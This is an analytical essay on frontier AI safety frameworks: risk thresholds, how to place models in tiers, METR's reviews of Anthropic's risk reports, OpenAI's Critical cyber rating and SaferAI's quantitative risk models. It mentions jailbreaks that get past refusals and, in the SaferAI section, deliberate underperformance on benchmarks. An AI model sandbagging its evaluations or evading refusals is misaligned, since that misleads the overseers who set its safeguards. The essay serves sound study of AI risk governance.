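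These rules cover the form of the tiers, but the developer largely chooses where each tier starts, so two companies could sign the same code and tolerate very different amounts of danger. Caputo and colleagues call this choice an important political question that companies are answering for themselves because regulators haven't stepped in.

### What the vague words decide

Suppose 2% of novices complete a set of laboratory tasks with a search engine alone, and 5% complete it with a model's help. The model has more than doubled the success rate, but 95% of novices still fail. Two evaluators could agree on these figures and still disagree about whether the model helps "significantly". A statistical test wouldn't settle their disagreement, because in a large enough trial even a rise from 2.0% to 2.1% would be statistically significant.

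Few developers put numbers in their triggers. Eight of the twelve frameworks assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds. One reason may be that a numerical threshold can force a decision at an inconvenient time. A draft of xAI's framework had specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cybersecurity. The final framework, released in August, had no such thresholds, though this doesn't establish why xAI dropped them.

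A numerical threshold tied to a particular test becomes useless once models score near the maximum or the answers leak. A good compromise would be to state the amount of help a model gives as a number, such as a tripling of novices' success rate, and let evaluators update the tests they use to measure it.

### The case for tiers in units of harm

Older industries often express their limits as probabilities of harm. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". They argue that capability thresholds show mainly that a harm is possible, which makes it hard to justify any particular level of safeguards.

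Caputo and colleagues want AI developers to move towards limits like the nuclear ones. One of their best arguments is that society bears the combined risk from all developers. Suppose ten companies each release a model that adds a 0.1% chance a year of the same kind of catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the total is about 1% a year, and a government can decide whether that is too much. It couldn't calculate a total if each company only rated its model's risk as "High".

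Measuring risk in units of harm also makes it possible to compare safeguards. Caputo and colleagues describe a risk budget, in which a developer estimates the chance of a given harm and chooses safeguards that bring it below the limit at an acceptable cost. In their made-up example, a new technique for making models refuse dangerous requests reduces elicitation by 10% and costs $500,000. A regulator that doesn't trust companies to make this trade-off could instead require particular safeguards in each tier.

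A tier based on harm can also change while the model stays the same. If someone publishes a new jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's refusals, the risk goes up even though the model's abilities haven't changed. Caputo and colleagues would reassess released models after such events, and they suggest that governments supply information about malicious groups, which companies are badly placed to collect.

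They consider cybersecurity a promising place to start. Analysts there have decades of experience and incident reports to draw on, and AI will probably cause minor damage to weak systems before it causes major damage to strong ones. There is far less data on biological attacks. The possible outcomes of losing control over AI systems vary so much that even their severity is hard to estimate.

### Are the estimates good enough to bind anyone?

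The main objection to harm-based tiers is that the estimates are too uncertain. Caputo and colleagues themselves accept that for some risks the figures have "unacceptably large error bars".

Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance per year of a cyberattack that causes $10 billion in damage, and a developer estimates the chance at 0.2%, with a 90% credible interval from 0.01% to 2%. The central estimate is twice the limit, but the lower end of the interval is only a tenth of it. A developer keen to release the model would need only somewhat more optimistic assumptions to get its central estimate under 0.1%, and outsiders would struggle to prove those assumptions wrong.

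A strict regulator could require the upper end of the interval to be below the limit. In this example the upper end is ten times the central estimate, so if that ratio stayed the same, a developer would need a central estimate below 0.01%. That might be the right amount of caution for a catastrophe. But a model could then fail mainly because nobody had studied the risk well, and a developer could pass by reporting an interval that was too narrow.

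Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, but not yet to determine decisions on their own. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable, and they think regulators should ultimately set these thresholds.

Their compromise doesn't remove the uncertainty. Anyone who chooses a capability threshold for safety reasons has to guess how much harm a given level of ability would lead to, and that guess is as uncertain as an explicit estimate of harm. The main advantage is that a company can make the guess before the model exists, when no release date depends on the answer, and outsiders can criticise it. This is a good reason to rely on capability thresholds for now, as long as the company publishes the reasoning that connects them to harm.

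### How developers' risk tolerances scored

Companies publish very little of that reasoning, judging by the December 2025 assessment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary treatment, and firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

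Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, with 22%. OpenAI followed with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

Companies did better at describing the harms they want to prevent. Meta got 75% for naming catastrophic outcomes in each area of risk. xAI got 50% for a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of attack, though it gave no tolerance for loss of control. But a figure for deaths or damage limits the risk only if it comes with a probability, and no company gave one. The best score for a tolerance that combined severity with probability was 10%, and Meta got its 10% just for saying it hopes to encourage research on quantifying risks.

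The same graders looked for evidence that a company's thresholds and safeguards together keep risk below its stated tolerance. Koessler and colleagues' compromise depends on this connection. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, partly for explaining why particular capabilities require particular levels of security. Half of the companies scored 10% or less.

The exact percentages don't deserve much weight. The graders had to decide what counted as "partially" or "moderately" addressing a criterion, and the one-point overall gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is meaningless. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and its criteria come from an earlier proposal that three of the same authors helped write. The grades cover only what companies put in their frameworks, so a careful company with a terse document could score badly.

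The lack of acceptable probabilities is a more reliable finding, since anyone can check whether a framework gives one. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The rewritten version 3 defines some thresholds in more detail, but none of the four includes a probability of catastrophe that Anthropic would accept.

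## Deciding which tier the evidence supports

A developer has to place each model in a tier. This is easy when the whole credible interval for an ability lies on one side of the threshold. The model that passed 33 of 60 cyberattack tasks had a 95% credible interval of about 42% to 67%. If the stricter tier begins at a true pass rate of 60%, the result is compatible with either tier because the interval includes the threshold.

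The choice of tier depends on which claim must be proven. Under a rule-in standard, the developer keeps the looser tier until the evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold. Under a rule-out standard, the developer applies the stricter tier until the evidence shows that the model has not crossed it. If proof means 95% certainty, and every pass rate was equally likely beforehand, a developer would apply the stricter tier at 43 or more passes under the rule-in standard and at 30 or more under the rule-out standard. For any result from 30 to 42, the two standards would put the same model in different tiers.

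If a capability has to be ruled in, a developer can also stay in the looser tier by testing very little. Requiring the developer to rule it out gives it a reason to test more, because more tests reduce the uncertainty. With 330 passes out of 600, also a rate of 55%, the chance that the true rate is above 60% would be under 1%.

### The cost of each mistake

The 95% figure is only a convention, and a developer can do better by comparing the losses from the two mistakes it could make. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Let A be the loss from needless safeguards, such as delays, engineers' time and refusals that frustrate honest users. Let B be the loss from missing a real crossing, which is the harm the safeguards would have prevented minus the losses they would have caused.

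The stricter tier is a mistake only if the model hasn't crossed, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. The looser tier is a mistake only if the model has crossed, so its expected cost is p × B. The stricter tier is therefore the better choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × A

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + B)

With 33 passes out of 60, there is a 21% chance that the true rate is above 60%. If B is nine times A, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The 21% chance is higher than that, so the stricter tier is right. Its expected loss is 0.8A, compared with 1.9A for the looser tier. The looser tier would be right only if B were less than about four times A.

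By the same formula, requiring 95% certainty of a crossing before adding safeguards makes sense only if needless safeguards do 19 times as much harm as a missed crossing, which is hard to believe when a missed crossing could mean catastrophe.

A developer doesn't have to repeat this calculation after every test. It can decide on a ratio of costs in advance and convert it into a safety margin, as here for a 60-task test with a threshold of 60%:

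| Cost of missing a crossing (B) | Break-even probability | Passes that trigger the stricter tier | Margin below 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A | 50% | 37 (62%) | none |
| 4 × A | 20% | 33 (55%) | 5 points |
| 9 × A | 10% | 32 (53%) | 7 points |
| 19 × A | 5% | 30 (50%) | 10 points |
| 99 × A | 1% | 28 (47%) | 13 points |

Raising B from 9 to 99 times A lowers the trigger by only four tasks, so a rough guess at B is often good enough. But these margins allow only for sampling error. If the tasks are so similar that 60 of them carry only as much information as 15 independent ones, the chance of a true rate above 60% rises from 21% to nearly a third. Weak elicitation would raise that chance further.

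The rule is less useful when B is much larger than A. If B is a million times A, the break-even probability is about one in a million, and no practical test could justify keeping a model out of the stricter tier. Every model would then get the same safeguards, and the tiers would serve no purpose. Developers can partly avoid this by making the safeguards less burdensome, for example by using filters that block only a few dangerous topics.

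The company also has a conflict of interest, because it bears much of A while B falls mostly on other people. If B is nine times A and the company would bear all of A but only a tenth of B, its break-even probability is 53% instead of 10%. At a probability of 21%, a company that counted only its own losses would choose the looser tier, although society would want the stricter one.

### Precautionary ratings in biology

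In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability for its previous models. It said it could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had the ability.

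Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people without specialist knowledge drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only ordinary internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic judged this close enough to its level of concern to justify the stricter safeguards. It kept the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

The ASL-3 safeguards, as Anthropic later described them, include classifiers that check conversations in real time, vetting for users who need an exemption, and controls against theft of the model's weights. The classifiers cover a narrow range of subjects, so A was fairly small for most users. Wrongly leaving the safeguards off could have contributed to a biological catastrophe, so a rule-out standard was the right one.

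OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

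Both companies said they were unsure whether their models had crossed the threshold, but neither published a probability. An outsider can't tell whether they acted on a 5% chance or a 40% chance, and so can't predict how they would treat the next borderline model.

### OpenAI's first Critical rating

The stakes were higher when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, so an unnecessary rating could delay the company's research.

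The best public evidence for the rating came in December. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes its tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network has strong security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

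GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which puts its true success rate above 78% at 95% confidence, so chance explains very little of the result. It is unclear how well one simulated network represents the "hardened targets" in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the models a head start. Both facts weaken the evidence. Thesis9 also notes that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, but this doesn't weaken the evidence, because the tier is supposed to determine which safeguards a model needs.

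Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another outside test, with more mixed results, in which the model tried to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the "Elite" category. One of OpenAI's two triggers for Critical is that a model can develop working exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems. Under a rule-in standard, these results would not establish that GPT-6 Astra can do this.

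Zero Energy is better evidence for the other trigger, carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. A model has to meet only one of the two triggers, and the institute regards its results as support for the Critical rating. The rating looks sound, because even someone who put the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at one in three should accept it if missing a crossing would do more than twice as much harm as the delay.

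### Anthropic's staff survey

Anthropic's judgements about automated research have been much more contentious. In February 2026 the company rated the catastrophic risk in this area as "very low", because it considered Claude Opus 4.6 far from able to fully automate research in key fields. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

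METR's May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Five of the 16 people first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

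The bigger problem is that no set of answers to the survey could have supported a finding of "very low" risk, because someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. If wrongly choosing the looser tier is nine times as harmful as wrongly choosing the stricter one, the stricter tier is right at any probability above 10%, so 16 sincere answers of "below 50%" don't settle which tier is right.

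The wording may also have pushed the answers down. The title mentioned ASL-4, the level Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on these people, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also doubts that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work, because of the results of its own randomised trials with software developers.

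Better answers would still not have been enough, because AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. In METR's example, models write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results, while people choose only the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, over months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. That is a reasonable basis for the conclusion, but a developer deciding on safeguards before release doesn't yet have months of public use to draw on. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

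Harder tests didn't resolve the difficulty. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model had made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue on an open-ended research task.

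### A speed-up just below two

By August, Anthropic had to decide whether it had met the "dramatic acceleration" condition of its new threshold, a doubling of the normal rate of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products. Anthropic found that its models had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before.

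Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

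Nobody can measure the speed of research accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic's indicators could give conflicting results for a single model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz compares two results for "Model 2", an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

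METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

METR published its own measurements alongside the review, after spending 11 weeks at Anthropic interviewing staff and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them:

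- Anthropic's scores on its capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers gave 1.4. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration.
- METR's overall judgement was a factor of about 2, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.
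- It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

If we treat the confidence interval as a credible interval, with probability falling smoothly on either side of 1.9, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true factor was above 2. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of data. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's figures include evidence from after July, so they don't show that Anthropic's August finding was wrong when the company made it.

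Others went further than METR. Anthropic stated in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from METR's public report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have produced agreement.

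Deciding whether to treat the threshold as met is easier than measuring whether it has been, because the decision also depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Under Anthropic's policy, the main consequence of crossing is that the company should make a strong argument that its systems are safe. That takes work, but it doesn't require the company to stop training or withdraw a model. Missing a real crossing could leave a dangerous acceleration without that scrutiny. If the probability of a crossing is 40%, Anthropic should treat the threshold as met whenever the harm of missing a real crossing (B) is more than 1.5 times the harm of a false alarm (A). If B were many times larger than A, a much lower probability would be enough. The central estimate was just below 2, so Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met in August, even though METR agreed that the risk itself was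 low.

### Changing the threshold

A developer can also keep a model below a threshold by moving the threshold. Anthropic lists updated thresholds for automated research and novel weapons in its August report, and OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework a month before it first rated a model Critical.

Developers have good reasons to revise a threshold. They write thresholds before the relevant models exist, and they learn more about the dangers as models improve. Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold to fit the threat better. More detailed wording can also make a company easier to hold to account. If Anthropic hadn't committed to a number, critics couldn't have argued over whether 1.97 was close enough to 2. A threshold that counts dramatic acceleration, with or without full automation, also covers the danger that METR found missing from the February argument.

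Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considers the new research threshold harder to understand but acceptable. He is more worried about the threshold for novel weapons, because the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far.

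But he wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count. A company in a hurry to release a model will tend to find reasons not to count a crossing, and committing in advance was meant to prevent that. He would still allow companies to loosen their rules on good evidence, but the evidence would have to be much stronger when a model is about to cross a threshold.

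That position is sensible, and the cost-ratio rule supports it. A company's estimate of B is probably more trustworthy if the company made it before it had a model to sell than if it made it in the week before a launch. A company that changes a threshold could report, for at least one more round of testing, whether its models would have crossed the old one. Readers could then see whether the new wording had changed the result, and use that to judge the company's reasons.

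## Estimating the chance of harm from a level of capability

A developer can use probabilistic risk assessment, a method from older industries, to estimate the probability of harm from a model's capabilities. Engineers trace the sequences of events that could end in an accident, estimate the probability of each event, and combine the results. Nuclear engineers, for example, use it to estimate how often a plant will suffer core damage. AI is harder to assess because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, whereas engineers know roughly how often breakers and transformers fail.

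The most detailed method for estimating harm from AI misuse comes from SaferAI, the organisation that graded the companies' frameworks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) aim to produce estimates of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages", which a regulator could compare directly with a risk threshold.

### SaferAI's six steps

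1. Choose scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity this gives about 560 combinations, and they keep a small number that are realistic and common.
2. Split each scenario into parameters. These are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate every parameter for a world without useful AI, from historical rates and incident reports. An expert in the field reviews the figures.
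4. Choose an indicator of what an AI model can do. SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and work for any model.
5. Ask experts to connect the indicator to the parameters. For about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they estimate what each parameter would be if that task were the hardest one the AI could reliably solve.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every parameter, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times.

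The fifth step uses a test score to estimate the chance of real-world harm. Nobody has measured how benchmark scores relate to the success of real attacks, so this step depends on judgement. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then revise them, but they don't have to agree. For each parameter, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

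SaferAI fits a curve to each set of answers. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, which can't go below 0 or above 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers it uses the PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the minimum is 1, the most likely value 10 and the maximum 100, the mean is 23.5. Experts asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which can be much lower than the mean when the range is as lopsided as this one.

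The probability that an attack succeeds can usually be calculated from the chances of its separate steps or routes. If an attacker must complete three independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 12.5%. If either of two independent routes would be enough, with chances of 30% and 40%, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%.

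### A worked example

Suppose criminal groups use an AI model to attack major companies. An analyst has a best guess for each parameter and is 90% confident that the true value is between a third of that guess and three times it. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Parameter | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 10 | 3.3 to 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 0.67 to 6 |
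| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 0.17% to 1.5% |
| Damage from a success | $2 billion | $0.67 billion to $6 billion |

Multiplying the best guesses gives 10 × 2 × 0.005 × $2 billion, or $200 million a year.

A Monte Carlo simulation would instead draw a value for each parameter from its range. One draw might be 16 groups, 1.3 attempts, a 0.9% chance and $1.1 billion, which multiply to about $206 million. Over many draws, the mean would be about $490 million, and the middle 90% would run from $22 million to $1.8 billion. These figures assume that errors in different parameters are independent. They also assume lognormal distributions, on which a true value three times the best guess is as likely as one a third of it. SaferAI's curves would give somewhat different numbers.

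The mean is more than twice the product of the best guesses because errors upwards raise it more than errors downwards by the same factor lower it. Tripling a number adds 200% to it, but dividing it by three takes away only 67%. Each parameter's mean is therefore about 25% above its best guess, and 1.25 to the fourth power is 2.44. An analyst who reports only the product of the best guesses, $200 million, leaves out more than half of the expected damage.

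Multiplying the four low ends together and the four high ends together would give a wider interval than this one, from $2.5 million to $16 billion. Reaching either extreme takes four large errors in the same direction, but independent errors usually partly cancel.

Modest amounts of uplift also compound, because the estimates are multiplied. If AI raised each of the four best guesses by half, their product would rise fivefold, to about $1 billion.

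The 90% interval describes uncertainty about the long-run average (epistemic uncertainty) and leaves out variation from year to year (aleatory uncertainty). The first three parameters imply 0.1 successful attacks a year, so about nine years in ten would have no damage and a bad year would have about $2 billion, with no year close to the $200 million estimate. SaferAI's published intervals have the same limitation. A regulator who wants the chance of losing over $1 billion in a given year would also need to simulate the individual attacks, a step that Murray and colleagues describe but left out to keep the method simple.

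### When the errors go together

The errors in the example probably aren't independent. If AI is more useful to criminals than the analyst thinks, more groups will try, they will try more often, and more of them will succeed. The next table shows the effect of correlation between the errors, measured on a logarithmic scale. The product of the best guesses is $200 million in every row.

| Correlation between errors | Mean annual damage | 90% interval | Chance that the average exceeds $1 billion a year |
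|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $490 million | $22 million to $1.8 billion | 11% |
| 0.5 | $1.9 billion | $6 million to $6.5 billion | 22% |
| 1 | $7.1 billion | $2.5 million to $16 billion | 27% |

Assuming a moderate correlation instead of none nearly quadruples the mean, even though every best guess and range stays the same. Anyone who publishes an interval like these should therefore also state what they assumed about correlation.

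SaferAI's simulation accounts for some of the correlation between parameters. Each draw takes all its parameters from the same expert, so an expert who gives high answers throughout raises the whole result. But the method doesn't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, though Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher chance of success would attract more attackers. It also assumes that benchmark scores are accurate. If weak capability elicitation or deliberate underperformance made the scores too low, every estimate based on them would also be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this error would outweigh every other parameter if the model included it.

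Multiplying the average success rates of an attack's steps also underestimates the chance of success when the steps are positively correlated. Suppose an attack has five steps. Against half of all targets, which are badly defended, each step works 90% of the time. Against the other half, each step works 10% of the time. Every step has an average success rate of 50%, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. The true rate is about 30%, because attacks that get through the early steps are mostly on badly defended targets, so they tend to get through the later steps too. To avoid this mistake, SaferAI asks for the chance of each step *given* that the previous one succeeded, which is 82% for the second step here. This works only if experts imagine an attacker who has already got that far.

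The final interval also leaves out some things that no range on a parameter could cover:

- The calculation gives no probability to routes of attack that the analysts didn't think of, which makes the risk too low.
- The PERT distribution has a fixed maximum, so it can't represent the rare, enormous losses of a heavy tail. This also makes the risk too low.
- SaferAI assumes that attackers have full use of the model's abilities and that defenders don't improve. Working safeguards and better defences would make the true risk lower.

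Some of these omissions make the estimate too high and others make it too low, so nobody can correct for them all by moving it in one direction. They are all forms of model error.

### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI first tried the expert mapping on one step of one scenario. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts about a criminal group that had already broken into a large company's systems and needed working malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of success at this step without AI.

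The indicator was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the fastest human team's solving time. The experts looked at five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success, assuming this was the hardest one its AI model could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle, including the discussion.

The estimates were 30% to 35% for the models of the time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. If everything else in the scenario stayed the same, there would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as much harm as without AI in the first case, and 1.6 to 2.6 times as much in the second.

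These numbers come from very few people. Of twenty experts invited, only seven answered every question, and the researchers removed two people's answers after finding that they had misunderstood what was being asked. In the published table of answers, the second-hardest puzzle has final estimates from just five people. Three in one discussion group gave 55%, 60% and 60%, and the two in the other group both gave 33%. The average is 48%, which is not close to either group's estimates.

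The high group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The low group thought that making malware is much messier than solving puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Since the members of each group had discussed their answers, the five estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to five. More data on AI models wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the groups disagree about what can be inferred from the puzzles about real attacks. Murray and colleagues conclude that the field needs tests closer to the real activity, such as trials of how much AI helps people, more than it needs further puzzles.

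GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles in 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 55% and 60% that autumn. Models have since become far better at hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs against a hardened network, which suggests that Cybench can no longer be used to tell the best models apart. The pilot's results for the top of the Cybench scale, where the experts disagreed most, are therefore probably the ones relevant to today's models.

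### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In December 2025 SaferAI published a much larger application of the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. It uses Cybench together with BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real software flaws.

The availability of human experts limited the study. Nine of the 43 people SaferAI approached agreed to take part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For that scenario alone, each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. For the other scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five fictional security experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

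In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than with no useful AI. It was higher still with an AI that could solve both benchmarks completely. Existing models increased the expected damage most for phishing. AI didn't consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse, and no single parameter accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

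In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, existing AI appeared to *reduce* the risk. This was partly because the AI estimators expected unreliable tools to hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the worked example above, replacing every range with its best guess would cut the mean from $490 million to $200 million. The apparent reduction in risk may therefore partly reflect how the estimators expressed their uncertainty.

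SaferAI compared human and AI estimators on the ransomware scenario that both had assessed. Their probabilities were similar, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, differed much more, with the AI estimates up to 70% lower. When these differences were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI's. The results for eight scenarios depend on AI estimators alone, so they may be far too low, though nobody knows whether the human estimates were right.

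Both the AI and the human experts made mistakes. The AI sometimes gave a lower risk for a model that could solve harder tasks, even though its instructions said that such a model could also solve all the easier ones. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. Someone whose answer is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range, but for some of the nine experts, the width of the range had almost no relation to how far their answers were from the others'.

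Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the comparisons can help set priorities. Their advice is about right for large differences, but the two apparent reductions in risk suggest that for smaller ones even the direction may be wrong. The study's best feature is that it publishes its estimates step by step, so a critic can dispute a particular number instead of the whole conclusion.

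### Asking for the final probability directly

It takes less work to skip the intermediate steps and ask experts how likely a disaster would be if AI reached a certain test result. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) put such questions about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters.

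The median expert gave this a probability of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The generalists gave similar answers.

People who answer such a question can consider routes to disaster that a step-by-step model would miss, and they don't need to combine the steps by hand. But two people who answer 0.1% and 5% may not be able to find out why they disagree.

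Someone told that AI has passed a hard test will infer that it has probably improved in other ways too, and their answer will include the effects of those improvements. So the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% also doesn't measure how much harm that one ability would do.

Most participants expected AI to reach this result only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Only asking the experts again would show whether they now put the yearly risk at 1.5%, because an expert who learns that AI passed the test five years early might decide that AI is more dangerous than they had thought, or that the test was a poorer sign of danger.

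The forecasts are more directly useful for comparing safeguards. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. With protections against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the median fell to 0.4%. Going by these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI.

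### Bands instead of precise figures

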